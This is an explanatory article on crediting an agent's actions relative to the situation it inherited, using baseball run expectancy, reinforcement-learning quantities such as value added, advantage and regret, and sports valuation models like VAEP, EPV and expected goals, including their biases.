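# How to credit an agent's actions relative to the situation it inherited

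## Why results alone misjudge whoever acts second

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much of a result each action produced. It is hard when many actions contribute to one outcome, and harder when the agent being judged inherited a situation from someone else. A software agent that receives a nearly finished program can succeed while adding little, and one that receives a broken program can do excellent work and still fail. Sports analysts have had a method for such cases since the early 1960s. They estimate the situation's value before and after an action and credit the player with the change. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, relies on the same subtraction.

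Relief pitchers in baseball show why it helps to account for the situation an agent inherited. A team bats until the fielding side gets three of its players out, which ends its half of the inning. A batter who reaches base safely becomes a runner, and he scores a run if he reaches home before the third out. The fielding side's manager can change pitchers at any point, even with runners on base. Those runners are the new pitcher's inherited runners, which announcers call a "mess to clean up", according to MLB.com's *Inherited Runner (IR)*.

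If a relief pitcher inherits a runner who then scores, the official scorer charges the run to the pitcher who put that runner on base. Baseball Rules Academy's *9.16 Earned Runs and Runs Allowed* reproduces the rule with its official examples. Suppose Peter walks Abel and Roger then replaces Peter. Baker hits a ground ball, and the fielders get Abel out at second base while Baker reaches first. If Baker later scores, the run is still charged to Peter, because the rule is based on how many runners a pitcher left on base, not which ones.

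These charges count toward the earned run average (ERA), which is nine times a pitcher's earned runs divided by the innings he pitched. Earned runs are those that scored without help from a fielding error or a passed ball (a catchable pitch that the catcher let through). MLB.com's *Earned Run Average (ERA)* calls it the most commonly accepted tool for evaluating pitchers but says it works less well for relievers. The rule is fair in one respect, since the reliever didn't put those runners on base, but it also means his ERA doesn't reflect how well or badly he handled them.

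### Two relievers with the same ERA

To see what goes missing, one needs an estimate of how many runs each situation usually leads to. Ben Clemens compiled a recent one for FanGraphs' *The Run Expectancy Matrix, Reloaded for the 2020s* (2025). He took the play-by-play logs of regular-season games, noted the runners and outs at each play, and averaged the runs that scored from there to the end of the inning. He left out the ninth and extra innings, because teams then play to the score and the home side stops batting once it has won. For 2021 to 2024 the averages are:

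| Runners on | 0 outs | 1 out | 2 outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| First | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Second | 1.14 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Third | 1.37 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| First and second | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| First and third | 1.82 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Second and third | 2.04 | 1.41 | 0.57 |
| All three | 2.38 | 1.63 | 0.82 |

Ames and Bell are two invented relievers. Ames comes in with the bases loaded and nobody out, a situation in which teams average 2.38 more runs in the inning. He gets a fly ball that scores the runner from third while the others stay put, then strikes out two batters. One run scored instead of the average 2.38, so Ames saved his team 1.38 runs.

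Bell comes in with the bases loaded and two outs, a situation in which teams score an average of only 0.82 runs in the rest of the inning. He gives up a double that clears the bases, then gets the last out. He has allowed three runs, 2.18 more than the average for the situation he inherited.

Both men leave with an ERA of 0.00 for the day because all the runs are charged to the pitchers they replaced. The record is just as misleading about those two. If each of them started the inning, when the expectation was 0.50 runs, and allowed no runs before he left, then Ames's predecessor raised the expectation by 1.88, to 2.38, and is charged with one run, while Bell's predecessor raised it by 0.32 and is charged with three.

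Counting how many inherited runners score would at least separate Ames from Bell, but it's still a crude fix because, as Baseball Reference's *Inherited runner* points out, some inherited runners are much harder to strand than others. Two relievers who each inherit one runner and let only him score get the same count. But on the 2021–24 figures, the one whose runner was on third with nobody out did 0.37 runs better than average, and the one whose runner was on first with two outs did 0.77 runs worse than average.

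Analysts therefore use the change in expected runs. For each play, they add the runs that scored to the expected runs afterwards, then subtract the expected runs beforehand. Expected runs are zero once an inning ends. The sum of these changes over a season is called RE24, for run expectancy across the 24 combinations of runners and outs. The sign is reversed for pitchers, because the fielding side loses whatever the batting side gains. *openWAR* (Baumer, Jensen and Matthews, 2013) calls this principle conservation of runs.

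Correcting for the inherited situation can change a reliever's record by about three runs per nine innings over a season. FanGraphs' *Relief Pitching in Context* put RE24 on the scale of runs per nine innings by taking the runs an average pitcher would have allowed in the same innings and subtracting the reliever's RE24. Dan Quisenberry's 1987 figure rose from an official 2.76 to 5.66, while Javier Lopez's 2004 figure fell from 7.52 to 4.13. The official count can be too high because a reliever is also charged with runners he leaves on base if the next pitcher lets them score. An official record that is off by this much is a poor starting point for judging skill, though the corrected figure doesn't settle how skilled either pitcher was, since a reliever's season is short and chance plays a big part in it.

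The rulebook does contain a small adjustment of this kind. If a reliever takes over partway through a turn at bat, for example with three balls and no strikes, and the batter then walks, the scorer charges the walk to the previous pitcher. So the rule-makers accepted that a pitcher can inherit a bad situation, but they had no way to charge a pitcher with a fraction of a run.

### The same subtraction in reinforcement learning

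Reinforcement learning has terms for the parts of this calculation. The *state* is what the evaluator records about the situation at a given moment. In the run expectancy table, it includes the runners and outs, but not who is batting or how tired the pitcher is. A *policy* is an agent's way of choosing actions in each state. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the task. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

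If each run counts as a reward of −1 for the pitcher and the task ends with the inning, Ames's return was −1 and Bell's was −3.

The *state value*, V(s), is the return expected from state s if play continues under a stated policy. With the bases loaded and nobody out, V is −2.38. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the return expected after taking action a in that state and following the policy from then on. The table doesn't list Q, so the Q values here are invented. Suppose Ames can throw his first batter either low sinkers, which tend to produce ground balls, or high fastballs. Sinkers have a Q of −2.20 and fastballs a Q of −2.50. If he normally chooses sinkers 40% of the time and fastballs 60%, the weighted average is −2.38, which equals V.

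A *baseline* is the expected result that one subtracts before giving credit. In this example, it is V(s). The three measures of credit that follow are easy to confuse.

*Value added* is the reward received, plus the value of the state after the action, minus the value of the state before it:

value added = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Say Ames throws sinkers and gets a double play that scores one run and leaves a runner on third with two outs. His value added is −1 − 0.38 + 2.38, or +1.00. If the ground ball gets through for a single instead, two runs score, runners end up on first and second with nobody out, and the same choice of pitch earns him −1.13.

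*Advantage* is Q(s,a) − V(s), or how much better an action is on average than the policy's usual play from that state. It is +0.18 for the sinkers, whether or not the ball gets through, and −0.12 for the fastballs.

*Regret* is how much expected return an action gives up compared with the best available action. If these are the only two options, the fastballs have a regret of 0.30 and the sinkers have none. If the agent's usual play is poor, an action can have a positive advantage and still have some regret. Researchers often add up regret over a run of learning. *Adaptive Discretization for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it as an agent's total loss, over all the episodes it plays, from using its own policy instead of the optimal one.

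Sports analysts and reinforcement learning researchers both use value added to credit an action. Powers's lecture notes, *Player Evaluation and In-Game Strategy* (2024), define a player's credit for a play as r(s,s′) + v(s′) − v(s), and give RE24 as the baseball case. Analysts of American football make the same subtraction with expected points, as *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics* (2024) describes. Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the temporal-difference error, or TD residual. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) writes it as r + γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. In baseball, a run counts the same early or late in an inning, so γ is 1 and the formulas are identical.

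The values of a pitcher's individual plays add up to the value of his whole appearance. Ames's three outs were worth 0.44, 0.48 and 0.46 runs to his team, which sum to the earlier figure of 1.38. The intermediate values cancel because the value of the state after one out is also the value before the next. To judge a whole appearance, an analyst needs only the runs that scored and the values of the states in which the pitcher arrived and left.

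Value added is also related to advantage. The average of r + V(s′) over everything that might happen after an action is Q(s,a), and the advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s). So value added is a noisy estimate of advantage. Schulman and colleagues show that it is right on average when V is the correct value function for the policy. Otherwise, it's generally biased.

That condition matters more in sport than it may seem. A learning program can treat a temporal-difference error as a sign that its forecast was off and adjust V, but a baseball analyst holds V fixed and attributes the whole difference to the player. If the table's value for a situation is wrong, the player gets credit or blame for the error.

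### What the subtraction leaves open

The arithmetic is simple, and nearly everything contentious about the method lies in what people feed into it.

Ames's credit depends on how someone chooses to value the state he inherited. He saved 1.38 runs by the 2021–24 table, 1.29 by the FanGraphs figures for 2015–19, and 1.69 by those for the first weeks of 2025, when there were few games to average. All of these use the same 24 states. A table that also recorded the ballpark or the next three hitters would produce a different figure.

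A situation's value also depends on the policy assumed for playing it out, so judging a player against that value compares the player with that policy. In the pitching example, V assumed Ames's own habits, as is usual in reinforcement learning. The real table averages over the whole league. George Lindsey, a Canadian defence consultant, published an early version in 1963 from more than 6,000 half-innings that his father had recorded. Albert recounts in *Beyond Runs Expectancy* that Lindsey warned his figures described a "mythical situation in which all players are 'average'". An average player is only one possible *reference player*, the real or hypothetical player whose expected result in the same situation serves as the baseline. Baumer and colleagues prefer the kind of substitute a team could readily find, because average major leaguers are valuable and hard to replace.

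Luck also affects results. Ames's sinkers scored +1.00 or −1.13 depending on where a ground ball went, so an evaluator has to say whether he is grading the choice of pitch or its result.

Ames also did not act alone. Powers credits the whole change to one player only if that player was solely responsible for it, which is rarely quite true, even in baseball. The lecture notes *Lecture 6* work through a single that Shohei Ohtani hit for the Dodgers in March 2024, with one out and runners on first and second. One run scored and the same bases were occupied afterwards, so the play was worth exactly one run. But Gavin Lux had to run home from second base for that run to score, and the subtraction doesn't show how much of it was his.

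The last choice concerns who created the starting state. Ames had no part in loading the bases, so it seems right to measure him from −2.38. But a starting pitcher might walk the first three batters of an inning and then strike out the next three. He saved 2.38 runs if measured from the moment the bases were full, more than Ames did, but 0.50 if measured from the start of the inning, the same as if he had retired three batters in a row.

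## How sports models put a value on a situation

The run expectancy table works because baseball pauses after every play and keeps returning to the same 24 states. Soccer, basketball and ice hockey rarely pause, and the players never stand in exactly the same places twice. To credit players in those sports, analysts need values for states that have no exact precedent.

Sports analysts have three main ways to estimate the value of a situation. They can average what followed similar situations, train a model on past games to predict the next score, or run reinforcement learning on a log of events. *Action Valuation in Sports* (Xarles, Escalera and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 methods from a range of sports. Many of them end by calculating V(s′) − V(s), the value of the situation after an action minus the value before it. They differ in how they estimate V, what they count as a good outcome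 and how far ahead they predict.

### Averaging past outcomes

The run expectancy table is the simplest case of averaging. Baseball Savant, Major League Baseball's statistics site, has a version based on the 2016 to 2025 seasons. The site also gives *win probability*, the share of past teams in the same situation that went on to win. A home team four runs ahead in the seventh inning, with two outs and a runner on third, has a win probability of 97%. The values in the tables don't depend on which teams and players are involved.

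Every fact added to the description of a situation leaves fewer matching past cases to average. In American football, a team gets four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. A useful description must include at least the down, the yards still needed and the position on the field, and few plays match on all three. In their 1971 work, Carter and Machol therefore averaged over similar plays, according to *nflWAR* (Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz, 2018).

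Another remedy is to estimate how often each situation leads to each other one, then work backwards from the scores. Suppose a soccer team with the ball in midfield gets it into the penalty area 10% of the time and otherwise loses it, and a team in the penalty area scores 15% of the time. Then the penalty area is worth 0.15 goals and midfield 0.015, even if the data include hardly any goals from moves that began in midfield. Xarles and colleagues classify this as a separate framework, the *Markov decision process*. Routley and Schulte, in *A Markov Game Model for Valuing Player Actions in Ice Hockey*, used a version of it on 2.8 million events and found that the same action could help or hurt depending on the context. Such methods usually divide the playing area into zones, so two spots a step apart can have different values if a zone boundary runs between them.

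### Predicting the next score

A model trained on past examples can avoid the zones because it learns how the outcome varies with distance, time and other factors. It can then be applied to combinations that were not in those examples.

Yurko and colleagues use this approach for *expected points* in American football. Their target is the next score in the same half, which counts as positive for the team with the ball and negative if the opponents get it. The inputs are the down, the yards needed, the distance to the end zone and the time left in the half, with extra indicators for the last two minutes and for plays close to the goal line. The model gives probabilities for seven outcomes: a touchdown (7 points), field goal (3) or safety (2) by either team, or no score at all. Expected points are then the average of the point values, weighted by those probabilities:

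EP = Σ y · P(next score = y)

For example, a team with a 40% chance of a touchdown and a 25% chance of a field goal, against 15% and 10% for its opponents, has expected points of 2.2.

The model was trained on 304,896 plays from 2009 to 2016. Plays from lopsided games got less weight, because a team that is far ahead may prefer running down the clock to scoring. The model was then tested for *calibration* on each season after training on the others. If a calibrated model gives a touchdown a 30% chance of being the next score on some group of plays, that should happen on about 30% of them. The average gap between the predicted and actual rates was about 0.013. It was about 0.022 for a simpler model, which ranked the outcomes from worst to best and assumed that each input had the same effect at every step of the ranking.

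A situation's value depends on what teams usually do in it, as the Philadelphia Eagles' most famous play, the "Philly special", shows. The Eagles faced fourth down, one yard from the end zone, with 38 seconds left in the first half of the 2018 Super Bowl. The model valued the situation at only 2.78 points because the next score on fourth down is most often a field goal. The Eagles scored a touchdown, so the play added 7 − 2.78, or 4.22 points. Part of that is credit for trying for a touchdown instead of the usual field goal.

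In soccer, goals are so rare that even a very good action seldom leads to one. Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2019), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, handle this with VAEP, short for Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities. One model estimates the probability that the team with the ball will score within the next ten actions, and another the probability that it will concede. The value of action i is

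V(aᵢ) = [P_scores(Sᵢ) − P_scores(Sᵢ₋₁)] − [P_concedes(Sᵢ) − P_concedes(Sᵢ₋₁)]

where Sᵢ is the state just after the action and Sᵢ₋₁ the state just before it. A pass that raises the chance of scoring from 0.02 to 0.03 but the chance of conceding from 0.01 to 0.03 is therefore worth −0.01.

The inputs come from *event data*, a log of each action on the ball that records where and when it happened and who did it. For each state, the models get the type, result and location of the last three actions, and the score of the game. Decroos and colleagues follow a Barcelona attack against Real Madrid in December 2017. Lionel Messi dribbled into the penalty area, which raised the scoring probability from 0.03 to 0.08. He then passed backwards, and the probability rose to 0.17, so the pass earned him 0.09. Aleix Vidal scored from the pass and got the remaining 0.83. If he had missed, he would have lost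 0.17.

VAEP's models used data from 11,565 games in seven European leagues and were tested on later seasons than those used for training. The scoring model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, was 16% lower than that of a forecast that always gave the average rate. The conceding model's score was only 3% lower. Teams concede within ten actions in about 0.5% of states, so the model has few examples to learn from, and the defensive half of VAEP relies on a much weaker forecast than the attacking half.

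The ten players ranked highest by VAEP in the 2017/18 English Premier League had a combined market value of €1,110 million, compared with €947 million for the top ten by goals and assists. This is weak support for VAEP, because fame and age also affect market value.

### Using the positions of all the players

*Tracking data* record the positions of the ball and every player many times a second. *A Multiresolution Stochastic Process Model for Predicting Basketball Possession Outcomes* (Cervone, D'Amour and colleagues, 2014) used these data to define *expected possession value* (EPV), the number of points a team can expect from its current possession given everything that has happened in it so far.

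The paper illustrates EPV with a Miami Heat possession from November 2013. EPV started at about 1.00. It rose to 1.34 as Norris Cole drove to the basket, then fell to 0.77 when he ran past it without shooting. His pass to Rashard Lewis brought it back to 1.00, and Lewis's pass to LeBron James made it 1.03. James then broke through the defence, and EPV had reached 1.62 by the time he attempted his layup. The official statistics credit James with two points but do not record Cole's missed chance.

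Expected possession value (EPV) is the average number of points over all the ways a basketball possession might continue. Calculating it takes two models. The first forecasts how players will move over the next moments and when the player with the ball will pass, shoot or lose it. The second covers the rest of the possession in much less detail, recording only who has the ball, which of seven regions of the court he is in and whether a defender is within five feet.

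Nobody can observe an expected value halfway through a possession, so Cervone and colleagues tested the forecasts that go into it. They fitted the model to 90% of their data, then compared its forecasts on the other 10% with those of versions that used less information. The full model gave the best forecasts for every type of event they checked, including passes, shots and turnovers.

Fernández, Bornn and Cervone (2020), in *A framework for the fine-grained evaluation of the instantaneous expected value*, brought the idea to soccer. The player with the ball can pass, keep it or shoot. Separate models estimate the value of each option and how likely players are to choose it, and

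EPV = Σₐ P(a | s) · E[G | a, s]

G is 1 if the player's team scores within 15 seconds, −1 if it concedes and 0 otherwise. The weighted average is calculated the same way as Ames's −2.38 in the pitching example, but with the policy of an average player in the data. For passes, the models cover every location on a 104 by 68 grid, since a player can pass into empty space as well as to a teammate.

The study used 633 Premier League matches and kept 127 of them for testing. On the test matches, the average gap between predicted and actual outcomes was 0.0023. The values being predicted are also small. One example situation has an expected possession value (EPV) of 0.024, and most passes and runs made without pressure change EPV by less than 0.01. A model can be well calibrated over thousands of situations and still be unreliable for a single pass.

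### Learning action values from a hockey log

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Ice Hockey for Context-Aware Player Evaluation* (Liu and Schulte, 2018) estimates the value of an action in a given state, Q(s,a), whereas the methods so far estimate the value of the state. Q is the probability that a team scores the next goal. The model was trained on a log of 3.4 million events from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. The log records the type of each action, the puck's location and speed, the score, the time left and whether a team is short of players because of penalties.

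A neural network learns Q with a standard algorithm called Sarsa. At each event, the program compares its estimate for that event with its estimate for the next one, or with the actual result once a goal is scored, and adjusts the earlier estimate towards the later one. The gap between the two estimates is the temporal-difference error, calculated here with Q instead of V. After many passes through the log, the estimates for earlier actions come to reflect the goals that followed them. The program only learns what tends to follow when NHL players act as they do, and doesn't play hockey itself or look for a better strategy.

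The credit for an action is its *impact*:

impact = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

A player's Goal Impact Metric (GIM) is the sum of his impacts over the season. Impact subtracts the value expected from the previous action before its outcome was known, which differs slightly from advantage, which would subtract V(sₜ). If a teammate's risky pass happens to get through, the formula alone would credit the receiver with that luck as soon as he plays the puck. The network's inputs include whether an action succeeded, which should limit the problem.

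Liu and Schulte compared GIM and six other ratings with 14 ordinary statistics, such as goals, assists and time on the ice. GIM had the highest correlation with 12 of them, including 0.93 with points (goals plus assists). It also had the highest correlation with the size of players' next contracts, at 0.67 for those signed for 2016–17 and 0.76 for the following season.

These results show that GIM identifies players whom teams already value, but not that it credits individual actions correctly. GIM is a season total, so players who spend more time on the ice have more chances to add to it, and its correlation with ice time is 0.84. It even correlates positively with penalty minutes. Liu and Schulte suggest that better players get more penalties because they spend more time on the ice and play more aggressively.

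They also report that a player's GIM halfway through the season correlates at more than 0.9 with his final GIM. But the final figure includes the first half, so the correlation would be 0.71 even if the two halves were equally variable and completely unrelated.

The whole field has the same difficulty because the true value of a pass is never known. Xarles and colleagues found that researchers check how well a model fits new data, whether it is calibrated, whether its player rankings look sensible and whether they agree with conventional statistics. The first two checks test the model's forecasts, while the other two mostly test agreement with existing opinion. Xarles and colleagues favour reinforcement learning because games are sequences of actions, but they found no common benchmark that could confirm this preference. They propose testing whether player ratings predict the results of future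 games.

### How the choice of target moves credit

For all these models, someone has to decide what counts as success. A soccer game averages about three goals, so some researchers train on shots, which are more common. Xarles and colleagues point out that this can reward a long-range shot with little chance of going in.

The soccer version of EPV counts only goals scored within 15 seconds of an action, so an interception 20 seconds before a goal gets the same training label as one that led to nothing. A longer time limit would include the interception, but also many actions that had nothing to do with the goal.

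Liu and Schulte chose the next goal over the final result as their target for a different reason. When a team leads by two goals with a minute left, nothing its players do is likely to change who wins, so their actions would get almost no credit if the target were victory. But a coach still expects them to play well.

Baseball analysts have both kinds of measure, so the effect is easy to see. *Win probability added* (WPA) is the change in a team's win probability during a play. As with RE24, the pitcher receives the batter's figure with the sign reversed.

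A home run with the bases empty adds one run in any inning, because it leaves the runners and outs unchanged, but its win probability added (WPA) varies widely with the score and inning. Bill Mazeroski hit one in the bottom of the ninth inning to win the 1960 World Series for Pittsburgh. It raised his team's win probability from 63% to 100%, according to a reader's comment on Baseball-Reference's blog.

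The same hit in the first inning would have added about 10 points of win probability instead of 37. That estimate comes from a similar play in The Hardball Times' *10 Lessons I Have Learned about Win Probability Added*, a single in the bottom of the first inning of a tied game that was worth 0.92 runs and 9 points. Home runs average 13 points, according to The Hardball Times' *Average Leverage Index of events*.

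So a player's WPA depends partly on how tense the game is when he plays. Tense moments shouldn't raise an average player's total, since his gains and losses should cancel in any situation, but they make each play count for more. A good relief pitcher whose manager saves him for close ninth innings will collect far more WPA than one who pitches equally well when the game is already decided.

Tom Tango, a baseball analyst, created the *leverage index* to measure this tension. It is the average size of the change in win probability that a situation can produce, divided by the average for all situations. The Hardball Times' *Crucial Situations* has his worked example. The home team leads by three in the top of the ninth, with opposing runners on first and second and nobody out, and its win probability is 0.841. To keep things simple, he allows only two results. An out, with a probability of 67%,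 raises the figure by 0.069, and a single, with a probability of 33%, lowers it by 0.140. The average change is

0.67 × 0.069 + 0.33 × 0.140 = 0.092

The average over all situations was 0.0346, so the leverage index is 0.092 / 0.0346, or 2.7. According to FanGraphs' *Get to Know*, 60% of situations have an index below 1 and only 10% have one above 2.

Dividing a play's WPA by its leverage index removes most of the effect of timing. Tango's article also covers a notorious inning from the 2003 playoffs, in which the Florida Marlins scored eight runs against the Chicago Cubs. Three Marlins hit doubles in it:

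| Batter | Runners on | Outs | WPA | Leverage index | WPA ÷ leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juan Pierre | None | 1 | 0.032 | 0.59 | 0.054 |
| Derrek Lee | All three bases | 1 | 0.363 | 5.18 | 0.070 |
| Mike Mordecai | All three bases | 2 | 0.194 | 2.92 | 0.066 |

Lee's double was worth 11 times as much as Pierre's in WPA, but only 1.3 times as much after the division.

The same holds over a season. Baseball-Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats* notes that a player who hits 30 home runs in blowouts and one who hits 30 in tied games have very different WPA, but look very similar once each play's WPA is divided by its leverage. The division doesn't work well in games that are nearly decided, where leverage is close to zero, so the site substitutes an artificial value there, which it calls "a bit of a hack".

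The divided figure also still values a play by how much it changes the team's chance of winning. With the bases loaded in the bottom of the ninth of a tied game, a walk wins it just as surely as a home run does, so both have the same WPA, and dividing both by the same number leaves them equal. That distorts a measure of how well a player hits. Plain WPA, without the division, is the better measure of which plays decided the game.

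### Difficulty that the recorded state leaves out

A model can account only for the parts of a player's situation that someone recorded, so the player's credit also includes the effects of whatever was not recorded.

Suppose that half the shots from a certain spot are taken with a clear view of the goal and go in 30% of the time, and the other half are taken through a crowd of defenders and go in 4% of the time. A model that uses only location gives every shot from that spot a 17% chance of going in. If one striker takes only the crowded shots and another only the clear ones, and both score at the average rate for the shots they take, the model rates the first 0.13 goals per shot below average and the second 0.13 above.

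If s is the full situation and x is the part someone recorded, a shooter's credit is off by V(s) − V(x). For the crowded shots this is 0.04 − 0.17, or −0.13. Over a season, these errors don't cancel for a striker whose team keeps giving him difficult chances, though they would tend to if every striker had the same mix of shots.

A model's description of the situation after an action can also be incomplete. If it leaves out where the defenders are, a midfielder who passes to a teammate with a clear shot gets credit only for an average shot from that spot, and the teammate gets the rest of the credit when he scores.

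The VAEP tests give some idea of how much accuracy a model loses when it describes a situation in little detail. When Decroos and colleagues gave the scoring model only locations, it improved on a constant forecast by less than a third as much as it did with the full set of inputs. Even the full set left out defenders' positions, which Fernández and colleagues include. Their shot model counts the opponents within three metres of the shooter and those in the triangle between him and the goalposts, and it also uses the goalkeeper's position.

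Missing information can also cause a model to overrate a player. VAEP has no input for the strength of the opposition, and Decroos and colleagues acknowledge that valuable actions are easier in weaker leagues. The five best young players they found in the French, Dutch and Belgian leagues had ratings from 0.50 to 0.62, compared with 0.34 to 0.41 for the five best in the stronger English and Spanish leagues. Weaker defending presumably explains part of that gap.

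Recent events can sometimes substitute for tracking data because they give some indication of where the players are. The hockey log doesn't include the positions of players away from the puck, so Liu and Schulte's network has a memory of up to ten events from the current possession. Without this memory, GIM's correlation with goals fell from 0.88 to 0.75. This suggests the memory adds useful information, though it's only indirect evidence about the missing positions.

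Some events are too unusual for any standard format to record. In the Cubs' disastrous inning, a fan reached for a foul ball that the left fielder, Moisés Alou, was trying to catch. The batter, Luis Castillo, then walked, and the Cubs' win probability fell from 0.924 to 0.873. By the usual rules, the pitcher, Mark Prior, is charged with the whole loss of 0.051. Tango estimated that a catch would have raised the win probability to 0.955, so in his tally he credited Prior and Alou with 0.031 for the fly ball and charged 0.031 to the fan. Tracking systems also leave out details. Cervone and colleagues warn that theirs omits the positions of players' hands and feet and how high they jump, and they recommend watching the film as well.

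A model can also record too much about the situation. If the state includes how good the player is, his skill raises the value he starts from, and he gets no credit for it. The basketball model includes the identity of the player with the ball, so when LeBron James receives it, EPV already reflects what he usually does. His average change in EPV is therefore zero, as it is for every other player. To rate him, Cervone and colleagues had to replace his starting value with one for an average player in the same position. Xarles and colleagues suggest that the state could instead include the skill of everyone except the player being evaluated, but they add that this gets complicated when several players act at once.

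## When the estimate of the situation is biased or uncertain

A model estimates what a situation is worth from the teams that happened to be in it, and they may not be typical. Suppose strong football teams average 5 points from ten yards out and weak teams average 4. If strong teams run 60% of the plays there, the model's estimate will be 4.6. A team halfway between the two would average 4.5, so it would look 0.1 points worse than average whenever it starts there, even though it is an average team.

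*Selection bias* is the distortion that arises because some players meet certain situations more often than others. *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics* measures it in American football. A team counts as good here if bookmakers favoured it by more than three points before the game, and bad if they favoured its opponent by more than three. Good teams run 32% of all plays and bad teams 26%. Every game with a good team also has a bad one, so the gap comes entirely from good teams running more plays per game. Good teams also average 0.7 more points per drive (one team's unbroken spell with the ball).

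Analysts deliberately left team quality out of their expected points models so that the values would describe two average teams. Instead, the values describe the team with the ball on a randomly chosen play, which tends to be better than average. Over all plays, this bias is only about 0.02 points (0.03, which is half the gap in plays, times 0.7). It should be larger near the opponents' end zone, which good teams reach more often.

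The paper corrects the model by adding the point spread, the bookmakers' predicted margin, as an input. Setting the spread to zero then gives values for evenly matched teams. The corrected model also gives every drive the same total weight in training, however many plays it contains. Since teams take turns with the ball, this stops good teams from counting for more just because their drives are longer. On drives held back for testing, the weighting lowered the root-mean-square error slightly, from 2.618 points to 2.593.

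Adding team quality to the model leaves fewer comparable plays for each combination of inputs. At some yard lines the model gave a team favoured by eight points a slightly higher value than one favoured by ten, which makes no sense. Mixing in artificial plays generated by a simpler model removed these quirks but made the forecasts a little less accurate.

The paper gives players' ratings only after the correction, so it doesn't show how much the bias had affected any player's rating. Even the corrected ratings are imprecise. Patrick Mahomes was clearly the most efficient quarterback of 2022, and Josh Allen and Tua Tagovailoa were clearly ahead of the rest. But the data did not show whether Lamar Jackson, in fourth place, was more efficient than Dak Prescott, in twelfth.

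Rugby has the same problem. According to *Kicking for Goal or Touch?* (2025), stronger sides take more than their share of the lineouts (throw-ins from the touchline) close to the opponents' try line, which may inflate the estimated value of a lineout there.

### Why excellent finishers look closer to average

In soccer, *expected goals* (xG) is the probability that a shot goes in, given its circumstances. Analysts often rate a player's finishing by *goals above expectation* (GAX), which is his goals minus the total xG of his shots. Even good strikers find it hard to stay above zero year after year. *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability* (Davis and Robberechts, 2024) assumes that finishing skill exists and tests three hypotheses about why GAX might fail to show it.

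One hypothesis is that chance hides finishing skill. Davis and Robberechts trained a simple expected-goals (xG) model on 43,110 shots from Europe's five biggest leagues, then simulated players who score a fixed percentage more often than the model predicts. A simulated player who is 25% better than average, about Lionel Messi's margin over his career, and takes 100 shots a season averages 2.4 goals above expectation, with a standard deviation of 3.0. He has a 70% chance of beating his xG in at least four seasons out of five. That chance is 42% for a player who is 10% better than average and takes 125 shots a season, and 19% for a player who has an even chance of beating his xG each season. Most players take far fewer shots. Only 9% of those who shoot at all take more than 50 in a season.

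GAX also combines shots that require different skills, and some that require none. Paul Pogba scored 17 goals from 242 shots worth 20.85 expected goals, which makes him a below-average finisher overall, yet he beat expectation from long range. Riyad Mahrez scored 14.61 more goals than expected over five seasons, but only 9.03 more without the 17 shots that deflected off another player.

The remaining hypothesis is that the baseline is biased. Good finishers take more shots, so they supply more of the model's training data. The model then gives a higher probability to the kinds of shot they favour, and their goals exceed the expected number by less. To measure the effect, Davis and Robberechts started with a model trained without Messi's shots, which put him 127.6 goals above expectation for his years at Barcelona. When they added 4,000 simulated shots by a finisher 25% better than average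 and retrained the model, Messi's figure for the same shots fell to 120.8.

Calibration, the usual test of an xG model, doesn't detect this bias. To pass, a model must predict the right number of goals for the shots in the data, a large share of which good finishers took. A model of the average player would fail because it would predict too few goals for the players who take most of the shots.

Davis and Robberechts correct for this with *multi-calibration*, a technique from AI fairness research that adjusts a model until its forecasts match the observed rates within each of many subgroups. They divided players into nine groups by position and shooting frequency, which gave nine xG values for each shot. They averaged these values, weighting each group by its number of players instead of its number of shots. The expected total for Messi's 1,862 shots fell from 247.4 goals to 225.0. He had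 scored 375, so his GAX rose from 127.6 to 150.0.

The correction made much less difference to the ranking of players. When Davis and Robberechts applied it to the 63 players who scored at least five goals in the 2015/16 Premier League, those who beat their xG did so by an average of 20.0%, up from 16.7%, but the ranking barely changed. This makes sense because the error depends on the type of shot, so it affects everyone who takes such shots. The bias therefore matters most when measuring how far above average a player is or comparing players who take very different shots.

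Bajons and Kook (2025), in *Rethinking player evaluation in sports*, make GAX less sensitive to the baseline by adding a second model. It estimates f, the probability that a given player would be the one taking a shot in those circumstances. Their version of GAX is a sum over every shot in the data, including other players' shots:

rGAX = Σ (Y − xG)(X − f)

Y is 1 for a goal and 0 for a miss, and X is 1 if the player took the shot and 0 if someone else did. Suppose xG is too high by 0.05 for one kind of shot, and the player takes one in five of them, so f is 0.2. Ordinary GAX lowers his score by 0.05 for each one he takes. With rGAX, he loses 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 on his own shot and gains 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 on each of the other four, so the error cancels as long as f is about right.

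To test the method, Bajons and Kook added 2,499 of Messi's shots to a season of data from the five leagues. They compared a baseline trained on all the data with one trained only on players who had taken 30 shots or fewer. When the baseline was the weaker shooters, ordinary GAX was higher for everyone, while rGAX changed much less. Without the added shots, the two measures agreed almost perfectly, so the refinement matters mainly when a few players dominate the data.

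They also warn against overcorrecting. A model should adjust for the strength of the defence, but not for the strength of the shooter's own team. He is part of why his team is strong, so adjusting for the team's strength would take away some of the credit he earned.

In ice hockey, a shot's outcome seems to depend far more on the quality of the chance than on who is shooting or in goal. *Expected by Whom?* (2025) found that adding the skill of the shooter and the goaltender to an expected goals model improved its accuracy by only 1–5%.

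### How little information a large dataset can hold

Bias would remain even with unlimited data. With real datasets, the baseline is also uncertain, often more than their size suggests. One widely used source for win probability in American football has 229,635 first-down plays from 2006 to 2021, but they come from only 4,101 games. All 56 or so plays from a game have the same label, a win or a loss. If a team wins on a lucky bounce in the last minute, every play it ran in that game is labelled a win in the training data.

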